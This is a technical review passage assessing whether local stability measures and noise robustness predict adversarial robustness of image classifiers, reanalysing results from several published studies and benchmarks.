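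The statistic ψ compares networks only within a group, so combining groups cannot distort it. Kim and colleagues are therefore not quite right to argue that ψ becomes ineffective where Simpson's paradox exists. Its weakness is that it averages over groups with very different τ values, so the average may describe few of them. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) had already made this objection for ordinary networks. In 1.6 million evaluations of how 24 measures rank networks, it found that averages hid serious failures and that no measure was reliable in every setting. Kim and colleagues propose π as the remedy, but π can still show the paradox because it combines networks that differ in the other seven choices.

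For the Lipschitz constant, both statistics are negative for all eight choices, so on average there is no reversal. The effect of mixing architectures is easier to see in measures of weight size. One of these, the logarithm of the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, is roughly between 50 and 100 for a ResNet18 and between 140 and 200 for a WideResNet-28-10, although both are residual networks. The measure's τ with the gap falls from 0.37 within one architecture to 0.18 for all three together, and its τ with test robust accuracy falls from 0.22 to 0.07.

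Holding the training method constant can have a similar effect. Earlier research proposed boundary thickness, which measures how wide the transition between two classes is, as a sign of a small gap, but tested it only with standard adversarial training. Kim and colleagues confirmed a strong correlation for networks trained that way, but across their whole collection τ was −0.02. A stability measure tested with only one training method may fail in the same way when TRADES or MART networks are included.

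### Predicting the robust accuracy itself

Ranking two networks by robustness is easier than predicting how robust each one is. Kim and colleagues tested such predictions with linear regression and reported R², the share of the variation in robust accuracy that the fitted line accounts for. R² was 0.16 for the local Lipschitz constant, 0.13 for KL divergence and 0.09 for the input-gradient norm. It was 0.10 for the number of parameters, which has only three possible values here.

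Even these low figures probably give the measures too much credit. For the same analysis of the gap, Kim and colleagues fitted

prediction = β₀ + β₁ × (loss under attack) + β₂ × (measure),

so every regression already included the average loss on attacked training images. They don't repeat the formula for robust accuracy, but they present that analysis as the same one with a different target, and the loss under attack again has no row of its own. If every regression does include it, the lowest R² in the table sets a limit on what the loss explains by itself, because adding a measure can never lower R² on the data used for fitting. The lowest value is 0.04. The Lipschitz constant therefore adds between 0.12 and 0.16, and the number of parameters between 0.06 and 0.10.

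An R² of 0.16 is close to useless for forecasting. The typical error is only about 8% smaller than it would be from guessing the average robust accuracy for every network. That figure is for the networks used to fit the line, and errors on new networks would probably be larger.

The regression apparently excludes networks that fail under attack, which are the easiest to tell apart from robust ones. For the gap, Kim and colleagues included only networks whose average loss on attacked training images was at most 1.5, and they don't mention a different rule for robust accuracy. If the same rule applied, the R² of 0.16 describes how well the constant predicts robust accuracy among fairly robust networks, while the τ of −0.40 comes from a collection that also contains very weak ones. The R² also doesn't show whether a lower constant goes with higher or lower accuracy among the robust networks.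 Kim and colleagues recalculated τ for this subset only with the gap, where the constant's τ went from −0.23 to 0.04.

Stability under noise added to the weights did better in these regressions, with an R² of 0.40 on unmodified images and 0.48 on attacked ones. This result may partly reflect how the networks were trained, because half of them were trained with weight perturbation, which aims at this kind of stability and also improves robustness.

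By contrast, every regression for the gap between training and test robust accuracy has an R² of at least 0.86. Most of this predictive power comes from the loss under attack. Training robust accuracy varies much more than test robust accuracy in these networks, so the gap depends mainly on how well a network resists attacks on its training images, which is what the loss measures. Adding the input-gradient norm gives a formula whose τ with the gap is 0.81. This value shows how well the formula ranks networks by their gap, not how well it predicts their robustness.

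### Beyond three residual networks

All three architectures are residual convolutional networks, and the two WideResNets differ only in depth. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and their use of only one dataset and one attack. The choice of attack can change how similar networks rank in robustness. In the results table of MAIR's *Make your AI Robust*, the code library developed from the study, the basic ResNet18 trained with MART is more robust than its TRADES and standard counterparts under PGD but less robust than both under AutoAttack.

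They extended the study to more than 100 models from RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and including transformers. This set was well suited to testing whether stability predicts robust accuracy across families, but they report correlations only with the gap. RobustBench already publishes each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so calculating the missing correlations would require only the stability scores.

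The extension does show that a correlation among models of the same architecture can be much weaker when architectures are mixed. For the CIFAR-100 models, the path norm, a measure of weight size, has an average τ of 0.55 with the gap among models of the same architecture, but only 0.09 when all the models are compared together. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding values are 0.24 and 0.02. The path norm doesn't measure local stability, so the Lipschitz constant's correlation might weaken less.

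No direct replication of the robust-accuracy results seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. The closest follow-up is by Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, who used the same code library and types of architecture but tested a different measure. Their effective dimensionality is

Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights and z is a positive constant. Directions in which the loss curves sharply add almost 1 to the sum, and flat directions add almost nothing, so the sum roughly counts the weight directions that matter. Like the weight-noise measure, it describes sensitivity to changes in the weights rather than in the image.

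Networks with lower effective dimensionality were more robust. The R² was at least 0.73 within each of the three architectures, far above the 0.16 for the Lipschitz constant. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because Khachaturov and Mullins fitted a separate line for each architecture, removed outliers, and predicted accuracy under attack as a fraction of clean accuracy. They also included ordinary networks, which have high dimensionality and very little robustness. A line through a cluster of weak networks and a cluster of robust ones can have a high R² even if dimensionality doesn't predict which of the robust networks are more robust. The trend was less consistent in the other designs they tested, and some VGG networks did better under PGD when their dimensionality was higher.

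*Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of measures that predict ordinary test accuracy, proposes a check that would also suit stability scores. Small changes to the training recipe usually have little effect on a network's test accuracy, so a good measure shouldn't change much either. One could retrain a network with slightly different settings, measure how much its Lipschitz constant changes when its robust accuracy does not, and compare that change with the differences in the constant between the networks it is supposed to rank.

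## Does the link hold between different architecture families?

Kim and colleagues varied the training recipe in hundreds of ways but used only three closely related architectures. Research on neural architecture search, in which an algorithm looks for good network designs, covers thousands of designs trained with the same recipe, though all of them belong to one broad family. Zhang and colleagues directly compared convolutional networks with a transformer, but they tested only four networks.

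### Thousands of designs with one recipe

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked every design in NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection for architecture search. The networks all have three stacks of identical cells with residual blocks in between, and differ only inside the cell. Each of a cell's six connections is a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that copies its input, or nothing. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, of which 6,466 are distinct. All the networks had the same ordinary training.

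Design alone makes a large difference to accuracy under attack. In the collection, 408 designs have the same number of parameters because each has exactly two 3 × 3 convolutions and no 1 × 1 convolution. Their accuracy, averaged over all attacks and attack sizes, ranges from 21% to 40%.

Jung and colleagues tested whether two scores could identify the more robust designs. The first is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the square root of the summed squared slopes of every class score with respect to every pixel. The second is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, a measure of curvature. Both scores ranked the designs well under a one-step attack, and under the other attacks when the input changes were very small. The rankings were much worse for larger changes, especially under the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses.

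The one-step attack follows the gradient at the image, and the Jacobian norm summarises gradients at the same point, so their agreement isn't surprising. That agreement doesn't carry over to stronger attacks. At ε = 1/255, the best design in the collection keeps 54% accuracy under AutoAttack's PGD. Searching for designs that resist the one-step attack found ones that averaged at most 23% under the same PGD attack, and searching for clean accuracy gave at most 19%. If searching by accuracy under a weak attack falls this far short of the best design, searching by a score based on the same gradients probably will too.

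At the usual ε of 8/255, networks given ordinary training have almost no robust accuracy left, so their ranking means little. The collection even includes a cell whose six connections are all empty. No information passes through it, so the network gives every input the same label. It is perfectly stable and keeps its 10% accuracy under attack, which places it above any working network whose accuracy falls below 10% at 8/255.

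### The same designs after adversarial training

Adversarial training gives the designs some robust accuracy to compare. In *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) retrained all 6,466 designs with seven-step PGD, using three datasets and three random seeds, which took about 107,000 GPU-hours. They report Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1 but is usually larger than Kendall's τ for the same data. The table shows how well each measurement predicts a design's CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 after adversarial training.

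| Measurement used to rank the designs | Spearman correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 0.970 |
| One-step attack accuracy after ordinary training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training | 0.382 |
| Kernel scores before any training | 0.60 to 0.62 |

A design's resistance to PGD after ordinary training is a poor predictor of its resistance after adversarial training, but its clean accuracy after either kind of training predicts it very well. This is probably because the collection contains many designs that learn badly and so do badly at everything. A stability score would have to compete with clean accuracy, which has a correlation of 0.985 and can be measured without attacks or gradients.

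The two rankings match less closely among the best designs, but choosing by clean accuracy still sacrifices very little accuracy under PGD. The most robust design reaches 48.2% under PGD. A search using only clean accuracy found designs averaging 47.8%, compared with 48.1% for the same search with access to PGD accuracy.

The kernel scores in the last row come from the neural tangent kernel, which compares how a network's output for different images responds to changes in its weights, so they don't measure local stability under input changes. Computing the kernel on attacked images instead of clean ones raises the correlation only from 0.598 to at most 0.619.

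Ha, Kim and Hwang (2023), in *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*, propose a score called CRoZe that is closer to local stability and also works on untrained networks. It starts with a network that has random weights and makes a copy with the weights shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The original receives a batch of clean images, and the copy receives the same images after a one-step attack. The score is then

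Σₘ Zₘ × Pₘ × Gₘ,

summed over the layers m. Z measures how similar the two networks' internal features are, P how similar their weights are after one training step, and G how well the gradients for that step line up. A high score means that the attack and the shift in weights change little.

Ha and colleagues trained 500 of the designs adversarially and compared CRoZe with a much simpler predictor, the number of parameters:

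| Accuracy being predicted | CRoZe | Number of parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained, clean images | 0.723 | 0.678 |
| Adversarially trained, PGD | 0.501 | 0.429 |
| Adversarially trained, AutoAttack | 0.458 | 0.375 |
| Ordinarily trained, clean images | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| Ordinarily trained, one-step attack at 8/255 | 0.826 | 0.756 |

CRoZe does better in every row, but not by much. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, a Spearman correlation of 0.458 means the score orders about 66% of pairs correctly, compared with 63% for the number of parameters. Some of its success may also come from size, because no layer can lower the total and designs with more layers therefore tend to score higher. CRoZe also predicts clean accuracy at least as well as accuracy under attack, which suggests it mostly identifies designs that learn well.

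These results also limit how far we can generalise from the 0.985 correlation. In Ha and colleagues' sample, the number of parameters correlates at 0.678 with clean accuracy but only 0.429 with PGD accuracy, which would be impossible if the two accuracies ranked the designs almost identically. Clean and robust accuracy must therefore agree much less in this sample than in Wu, Liu and colleagues' sample, perhaps because the training schedules differ.

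### One transformer and three convolutional networks

Zhang and colleagues trained four well-known architectures on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. This attack looks for a small ℓ2 change that flips the prediction, with no fixed limit ε on the size of the change. They estimated each network's local Lipschitz constant from the slope at each image alone, without searching around it. Attack success is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies after the attack.

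| Network | Local Lipschitz constant | Fisher norm | CW success | PGD success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet121 | 0.47 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The paper describes the correlation as strong. For the Lipschitz constant, τ is 0.67 with CW success and 0.33 with PGD success, and the Fisher norm gives the same values because it ranks the networks in the same order. The three convolutional networks are in the same order on both stability measures and both attacks, so every reversed pair involves the transformer, ViT-B-16. Both measures rank it as the second most stable of the four networks, but it is the second most vulnerable to CW and the most vulnerable to PGD.

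Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had been trained against CW. That is a reason to give them more weight, since a network that resists only the attack it was trained on isn't robust. PGD also succeeded far more often than CW on all four networks, so it gives the tighter estimate of their robustness.

The attack results seem to come from a very small sample. The paper describes samples of 500 images, but all eight percentages are exactly what 100 images would give. For ViT-B-16, for instance, they fit 66 correctly classified images, of which CW flips 26 and PGD flips 64. On this reading we can also recover the accuracies, which the paper doesn't report:

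| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under CW | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet121 | 77% | 35% | 4% |
| ResNet18 | 74% | 57% | 8% |
| ViT-B-16 | 66% | 40% | 2% |
| VGG16 | 84% | 72% | 37% |

The order of DenseNet121 and ViT-B-16 under PGD depends on a difference of two images, since one network classifies four attacked images correctly and the other classifies two. Three of the four networks have almost no robust accuracy, and only VGG16's is clearly higher.

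VGG16's result may also be unreliable. In the paper's appendix, PGD succeeds on only 77% of images for an ordinarily trained VGG16, compared with 99% or more for the other three designs. Ordinary training normally gives no protection at this attack size, so PGD may be failing because VGG16's gradients are too small to follow. Small gradients would also lower its Lipschitz constant and Fisher norm. Without VGG16, the Lipschitz constant's τ falls to 0.33 for CW and −0.33 for PGD.

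Another version of the Fisher score, the average of 1/‖F‖₂, ranks the four networks in the same order as CW, with scores of 5 for DenseNet121, 77 for ViT-B-16, 125 for ResNet18 and 97,686 for VGG16. If every image had VGG16's average norm of 0.09, VGG16's score would be only about 11. Almost all of the 97,686 must therefore come from images with a norm close to zero, which usually means extremely confident predictions. A separate CIFAR-10 comparison in the appendix gives VGG16 the lowest score of the four, 1.04, and ViT-B-16 the highest, 11.44. The training may have differed, but a score that ranks the same architecture first in one comparison and last in another is hard to use as a property of the architecture.

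Results on two other datasets allow a few more comparisons between ResNet18 and the transformer:

| Dataset | Lipschitz constant, ResNet18 / ViT-B-16 | CW success | PGD success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 / 0.25 | 22.97% / 39.39% | 89.19% / 96.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 62.07% / 65.22% | 94.83% / 93.48% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 / 0.29 | 37.08% / 20.25% | 98.88% / 98.73% |

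The transformer has the lower constant on all three datasets, but it resists attack better in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three. The constant therefore predicts robustness no better than chance in these comparisons. One of the three favorable results is PGD on the X-rays, where the percentages are consistent with each network classifying just one image correctly under attack.

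The link also fails when the architecture stays the same and the dataset changes. For ResNet18, the Lipschitz constant falls from 0.57 on the X-rays to 0.29 on CIFAR-100 and 0.17 on ImageNet, while the CW attack's success rate rises from 37% to 62% and 95%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different distribution of ImageNet's images and list dependence on the data as a limitation of their score. The number of classes probably matters too. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the two highest class scores are likely to be close together, and a small input change can reverse their order even when the Lipschitz constant is low.

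Zhang and colleagues present the Fisher score as a diagnostic tool, but they also write that its two versions can replace CLEVER and CW "to some extent". Their evidence for replacing CW is that four networks fall in the same order under both measures.

### Bounds that depend on the design

Zhang and colleagues' theoretical ranking (DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18, ViT-B-16) places VGG16 second from the bottom, although it is the most robust network in every column of their results. The τ between the theoretical order and CW success is 0.

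The upper bounds behind this ranking multiply one factor per layer or block, and the factor depends on the design:

- A plain layer, as in VGG16, contributes the norm of its weights, ‖W‖.
- A residual block contributes 1 + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖, because it adds its input to the output of two layers.
- A DenseNet layer contributes 1 + ‖W‖, because later layers receive both its output and everything before it.
- A transformer block contributes 1 + √h‖Wⱽ‖‖Wᴼ‖ + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖. The middle term covers the h attention heads, which exchange information between patches, and the last covers two ordinary layers.

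Zhang and colleagues ignore the actual norms of the trained weights when they rank the designs. If we set every norm to 1 and use the paper's layer counts and eight attention heads, the bounds are:

| Network | Upper bound on amplification |
| --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 1 |
| ResNet18 | 128 |
| ViT-B-16 | about 160 million |
| DenseNet121 | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |

This order puts VGG16 first and ViT-B-16 third in robustness, which differs from the published ranking but happens to match the order under CW. The match is weak evidence because small differences in the weights can reorder the designs. If the norms in VGG16 were 2 instead of 1, its bound would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536, far above ResNet18's 128. The gaps between the bounds also come mostly from counting skip connections and layers, while the measured Lipschitz constants of the four networks differ only by a factor of about seven.

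For transformers, the bound also isn't always valid. Attention replaces each patch's vector with a weighted average of the vectors from all the patches. The derivation assumes that this averaging cannot enlarge a change, because the weights for each patch add up to 1. But if every patch puts all its weight on the same patch, a change to that patch appears in all the outputs. ViT-B-16 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches, so the ℓ2 size of the change would grow by a factor of √196 = 14 in a single layer.

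An input change can also alter the attention weights themselves. The bound on this effect is

2‖Wⱽ‖‖W^Q‖‖W^K‖‖H‖² / (n√dₖ),

where H contains the vectors for all n patches, W^Q and W^K are the matrices that determine the attention weights, and dₖ is the size of each head. Zhang and colleagues drop this term on the grounds that n and dₖ are large. However, ‖H‖² can grow in proportion to n, which cancels the n in the denominator. ViT-B-16 uses vectors of length 768 and heads of size 64, so with weight norms of 1 and the usual normalization, the term could be as large as 2 × 768/8 = 192. The term they keep is 1.

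The actual effect in a trained transformer may be much smaller than 192, which is a worst case. But it means bounds for transformers and convolutional networks can be wrong in different ways. A convolution applies the same weights to every image, while attention computes its weights from the image, so attention's sensitivity depends much more on the input.

### Why the same slope can mean different things

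The measured slopes avoid these errors but may still not be comparable between families, and scale is one likely cause. On the reading above, ViT-B-16 is the least accurate of the four networks, with 66% clean accuracy. Less accurate networks usually have smaller margins and often smaller slopes, so the transformer could look more stable than a ResNet and still be easier to attack. Dividing each margin by the slope, as the original CLEVER does, would show whether this explains the reversals, but Zhang and colleagues don't report margins.

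Differences in curvature could also affect whether the link holds between families. In a convolutional network with ReLU units, the scores are linear except at kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. In a transformer, the input determines both the attention weights and the values they multiply, so the scores curve even between kinks. Standard vision transformers also replace ReLU with a smooth function, GELU. The slope at the image may therefore approximate the scores well over a different distance in each family. Transformers don't always curve more over the size of an attack, since a ReLU network can have very many kinks within the same distance. Measuring the error of the linear approximation in both families, as Qin and colleagues did for wide residual networks, would show which one departs more from linearity.

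The mismatch between ℓ2 slopes and an ℓ∞ attack could matter even more than usual here, because Zhang and colleagues enlarge every CIFAR-10 image to 224 × 224 pixels. The attacks probably act on the enlarged images. If so, the attacker controls 150,528 values, and the gradient's ℓ1 norm can be up to 388 times its ℓ2 norm, compared with 55 times at the original size. A transformer that works with patches may well spread its gradient over the pixels differently from a network of small filters. That difference could help explain why the transformer looks worse under PGD than under CW, an ℓ2 attack.

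### Scores based on features, margins or frequencies

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a software framework for testing robustness, uses a score called RDI to screen models before running attacks. Talluri reports a stronger correlation for this score, with a τ of 0.82 between RDI and AutoAttack accuracy on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench.

To compute RDI, one runs the model on 500 labelled images and records the features in the layer just before the output. The average of the features for each class is that class's centre. Two distances follow: d_inter, the average distance between the centres of different classes, and d_intra, the average distance from an image's features to its own centre. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

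RDI = (d_inter − d_intra) / d_inter,

with negative values set to zero. If the centres are 10 units apart on average and the images lie 4 units from their own centres, RDI is 0.6.

RDI measures how far apart the classes are in a model's features. It doesn't measure local stability, because it is computed without changing any input or taking a gradient with respect to one, so it doesn't show how far a small change in the pixels can move those features. An ordinarily trained network can group its features tightly by class and still fail on every attacked image. Talluri's comparison doesn't include such networks, since all ten models are adversarially trained.

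The exact correlation is unclear. The published scores for the ten models put 42 of the 45 pairs in the right order, which gives a τ of 0.87, higher than the 0.82 reported in the text. A separate test of the framework's components gives 0.78 for RDI alone. Talluri chose the cut-offs between "high", "moderate" and "low" robustness using the same ten models, so there is no independent check of them.

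The same framework happens to contain evidence about local stability. It computes the average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient for each model and flags high values as a sign of gradient masking. This is simply the input-gradient norm, the most basic stability measure. Here are the published values for the ten models, in order of robust accuracy:

| Model | Loss-gradient norm | RDI | Robust accuracy |
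| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pang 2022, WRN-70 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 71.07% |
| Wang 2023, WRN-70 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 70.69% |
| Rebuffi 2021, WRN-70-16 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 66.56% |
| Gowal 2021, WRN-70-16 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 66.10% |
| Gowal 2020, WRN-70-16 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi 2021, WRN-28-10 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 64.58% |
| Xu 2023, WRN-28 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 63.89% |
| Gowal 2021, WRN-28-10 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 63.38% |
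| Sehwag 2021, ResNeSt | 0.11 | 0.48 | 60.27% |
| Wong 2020 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 43.21% |

The model with the smaller gradient is more robust in 39 pairs and less robust in four, and two pairs are tied. That gives a τ of 0.78, not far below RDI's 0.87. The component test gives only 0.54 for the gradient norm, and Talluri doesn't explain the difference. The two models flagged for gradient masking are the two least robust.

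A τ of 0.78 is much higher than the 0.17 that Kim and colleagues found for the same kind of measure across their 1,344 networks (with the sign reversed so that stability counts as positive). Part of the reason is probably that the comparison with the higher τ includes no ordinarily trained networks, whose confidence makes their loss gradients misleadingly small. Clean accuracy may also contribute, because a more accurate model tends to have a smaller average loss gradient even if its scores are equally steep.

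Neither result shows that a score can compare families, because all ten models are convolutional networks with residual connections. Talluri acknowledges that nobody has validated RDI on vision transformers and expects their features to have a different geometry. The proposed solution is to calibrate RDI separately for convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models, by fitting a rising curve from the raw score to the AutoAttack ranking within each group. This might make the scores comparable, but it first requires attack results for perhaps 5 to 20 models from each family, so it wouldn't work for the first model of a new design.

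Talluri lists GREAT Score among the framework's tools but doesn't include it in the comparison of ten models. GREAT Score uses a generative model to produce test images, then averages a quantity based on the classifier's margin across them. Like RDI, it doesn't measure the slope of the individual classifier, so differences in confidence between families could affect it.

The spectral robustness score comes from *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025). To compute it, an image is divided into frequency bands, from broad shapes to fine detail, and each band is given a Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the result over all combinations of the other bands. The score summarises how a model's reliance is spread across the bands, and Luo reports that it correlates with error under attack. But removing a whole band usually changes an image a lot, so the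 score might help explain why some designs are fragile, for instance because they depend on fine detail, without measuring how stable their output is near a particular image.

### Language models

Local stability is harder to define for text than for images because a word can't change by 3% the way a pixel can. An attacker has to replace, add or remove characters or words, and these changes have no natural gradient. One can measure the slope with respect to the vectors that represent the words inside the model, but most small changes to those vectors don't correspond to any text an attacker could write. A model could therefore have a steep slope in directions that no attacker can use.

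Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments only on images, as did Talluri. Zhang and colleagues' Fisher score could in principle apply to a text classifier, since it requires only class probabilities and gradients with respect to some continuous input. They note that models that generate text would require a new definition because their output isn't a single class, and that the score would take a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. A language model chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so at one gradient per class, scoring a single prediction would take tens of thousands of gradients without an approximation.

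## Does resistance to random noise predict resistance to attack?

A simpler way to test stability is to add random noise to an image many times and count how often the prediction changes. This requires no gradients and no search for the worst change. Average-case stability is the probability that the predicted class survives the noise:

P(argmaxₖ fₖ(x + η) = argmaxₖ fₖ(x)),

where fₖ is the score for class k and η is usually Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for each input value. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Efficient Estimation of Average-Case Robustness for Multi-Class Classification*, call this probability average-case robustness. They point out that if noise limited to the allowed changes ever flips the prediction, an adversarial example exists. The difficulty is in measuring a very small probability. For small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they needed about 10,000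 noisy copies of each image to get a settled estimate, and even that many copies cannot distinguish a flip probability of zero from one in a million.

*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a related measure based on how much a network's error grows with the noise level σ. The paper uses it to rank five datasets, with one network per dataset and no attacks, so the results don't show whether the measure can rank models.

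### Why noise rarely finds the worst direction

For a two-class linear classifier, where the predicted class leads by g(x) = w · x + b and the boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of r = g/‖w‖₂, we can calculate average-case stability exactly. Noise changes g by w · η, which is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The prediction flips if g falls below zero, so

P(flip) = Φ(−g/(σ‖w‖₂)) = Φ(−r/σ),

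where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z.

The number of input values, d, doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects the length of the noise. The squared length is the sum of d squared values that average σ² each, so the length is close to σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. If the distance to the boundary is r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the noise typically has a length of about 5.5, eleven times that distance. It flips the prediction with probability Φ(−5), about 3 times in 10 million, while a step of just over 0.5 straight toward the boundary always flips it.

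Only the part of the noise that points toward or away from the boundary matters, and its typical size is σ regardless of d. Random noise of length R therefore moves the image about R/√d toward or away from the boundary, while an attacker can move it the full R toward the boundary. For example, noise that flips 1% of predictions has σ = r/2.33, so its length is about r√d/2.33. The smallest successful attack has length r, so the noise is 24 times as long as the attack for a CIFAR-10 image and 167 times as long for a 224 × 224 colour image.

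Han and colleagues extend the formula to several classes and apply it to networks by replacing each score gap gⱼ with its linear approximation at the image. The result depends on the ratios gⱼ/(σ‖∇gⱼ‖₂), so, unlike the local Lipschitz constant, it does not change when the scores are rescaled. Like other measures computed only at the image, it can be wrong when the scores are nonlinear nearby.

### Networks that survive noise and fail under attack

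Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a similar result for noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius R around the image. If the boundary is flat and at distance r, the probability of a flip is at most

½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

For r = 0.5 and R = 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions, this is less than 2 in a million.

They also construct a problem in which a classifier is accurate and stable under noise, yet vulnerable almost everywhere. The points of each class are spread through a ball of radius 1, and the classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between the two centres. If the centres are 0.2 apart, the points are evenly spread and d = 3,072, their bounds imply that the classifier gets at most 1 point in 10 million wrong. An attack of size 0.2 then succeeds on all but at most 1 in 10 million, but noise from a ball of the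 same radius flips at most about 2 in 100,000. Almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to any plane through its centre, so nearly every point is about 0.1 from the boundary. An attack of size 0.2 can cross that distance, but most noise from a ball of that radius doesn't.

In a second construction, the classes are two half-balls with their flat faces toward each other. If the faces touch, random noise flips the predicted class of a fixed share of points however large d gets, because a typical point is only about 1/√d from the boundary and noise of a fixed length moves it a similar distance toward or away from the boundary. With any fixed gap between the faces, that share shrinks exponentially as d grows, but an attack slightly larger than half the gap still succeeds on almost every point. Sutton and colleagues conclude that a small margin can keep random tests from detecting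 a classifier's vulnerability.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 45 small convolutional networks, one for each pair of classes. The attack moved each image along its loss gradient and recorded the shortest step, up to an ℓ2 length of 5, that changed the prediction. Each vulnerable image then received 2,000 random changes, scaled to a multiple of that length. The table shows the median result on test images for nine of the pairs.

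| Change to the image | Share misclassified |
| --- | --- |
| Attack | 89.96% of correctly classified images |
| Noise, up to 2 times as long | 0.17% of vulnerable images |
| Noise, up to 5 times as long | 2.57% of vulnerable images |
| Noise, up to 10 times as long | 40.57% of vulnerable images |

An image counts as misclassified if any of the 2,000 random changes fools the model, so a single change typically has a much lower success rate. On ImageNet, where images have far more pixels, random noise ten times as large as the attack fooled a ResNet50 on only 2.5% of vulnerable images and a VGG19 on 1.4%.

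These results show that resistance to random noise does not imply resistance to attack. However, the average attack length ranged from 0.37 to 1.41 across the nine pairs, so some attacks exceeded the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The attack also followed a single gradient, so it may have missed closer adversarial examples.

The noise results suggest that the attack overestimated the distance to the decision boundaries. If the boundaries were flat and as far away as the attack indicated, random noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation would have flipped fewer than 1 in 5,000 vulnerable images in 2,000 tries each. It actually flipped 41%. A flat boundary at 60% of the measured distance would produce about one flip in 2,000 tries. Curved boundaries could also explain the extra flips, especially since noise this strong often pushes pixels outside their valid range.

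### Using noise to estimate the distance to an error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples have the same cause. They run the linear formula in reverse. If a share μ of noisy copies is misclassified, a flat boundary must be at distance

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives r = 0.23, although the noise has a length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. On this view, adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as we should expect from networks' error rates on noisy images.

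To test this, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image was misclassified 1% of the time, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. They used ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most results were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, with errors farther away than its noise results implied. Each point in their comparison is the median of 50 images, so the formula may be less accurate for individual images.

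They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share μ < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies is misclassified, at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. So if σ = 0.1 and the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is 0.5, the error rate is at most about 3 in 10 million.

The theorem shows that a model must make very few errors in noise to resist attacks on noisy images, but not that making few errors is enough. A flat boundary is the best case, and an attacker could easily reach a thin region of errors close to the image, even if that region adds almost nothing to the error rate in noise. The theorem also concerns attacks that start from the noisy copies, whereas robust accuracy is measured under attacks on the original image.

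### How both findings can hold

The two papers rely on nearly the same geometry but keep different quantities fixed as d grows. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the noise, so the noise per pixel shrinks and flips become exponentially rare. Ford and colleagues fix the noise per pixel, so the total length grows with √d and the flip rate for a boundary at a given distance stays the same.

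We can apply Ford and colleagues' formula to two images that Sutton and colleagues describe in detail. For a picture of a cat, noise of length 19.41 caused 83 errors in 2,000 tries, which puts a flat boundary at a distance of 0.61. The attack found an error at a distance of 1.94. For an aeroplane, noise of length 3.92 caused four errors, which puts the boundary at 0.20, and the attack found an error at 0.39. The estimates are within a factor of about three of the attack's distances, and a stronger attack might well have found closer errors.

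Resistance to noise of about the same length as an attack is therefore almost no evidence of resistance to the attack. The noise level at which the model starts to fail is much more informative. If the boundary is 0.5 away, producing a 1% error rate takes noise with σ = 0.21 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which makes the image visibly noisy. A few hundred noisy copies are enough to detect errors this common. But the noise has a length of about 12, so estimating the distance to the boundary this way requires assuming that the boundary is roughly flat over a region much larger than the one an attacker uses.

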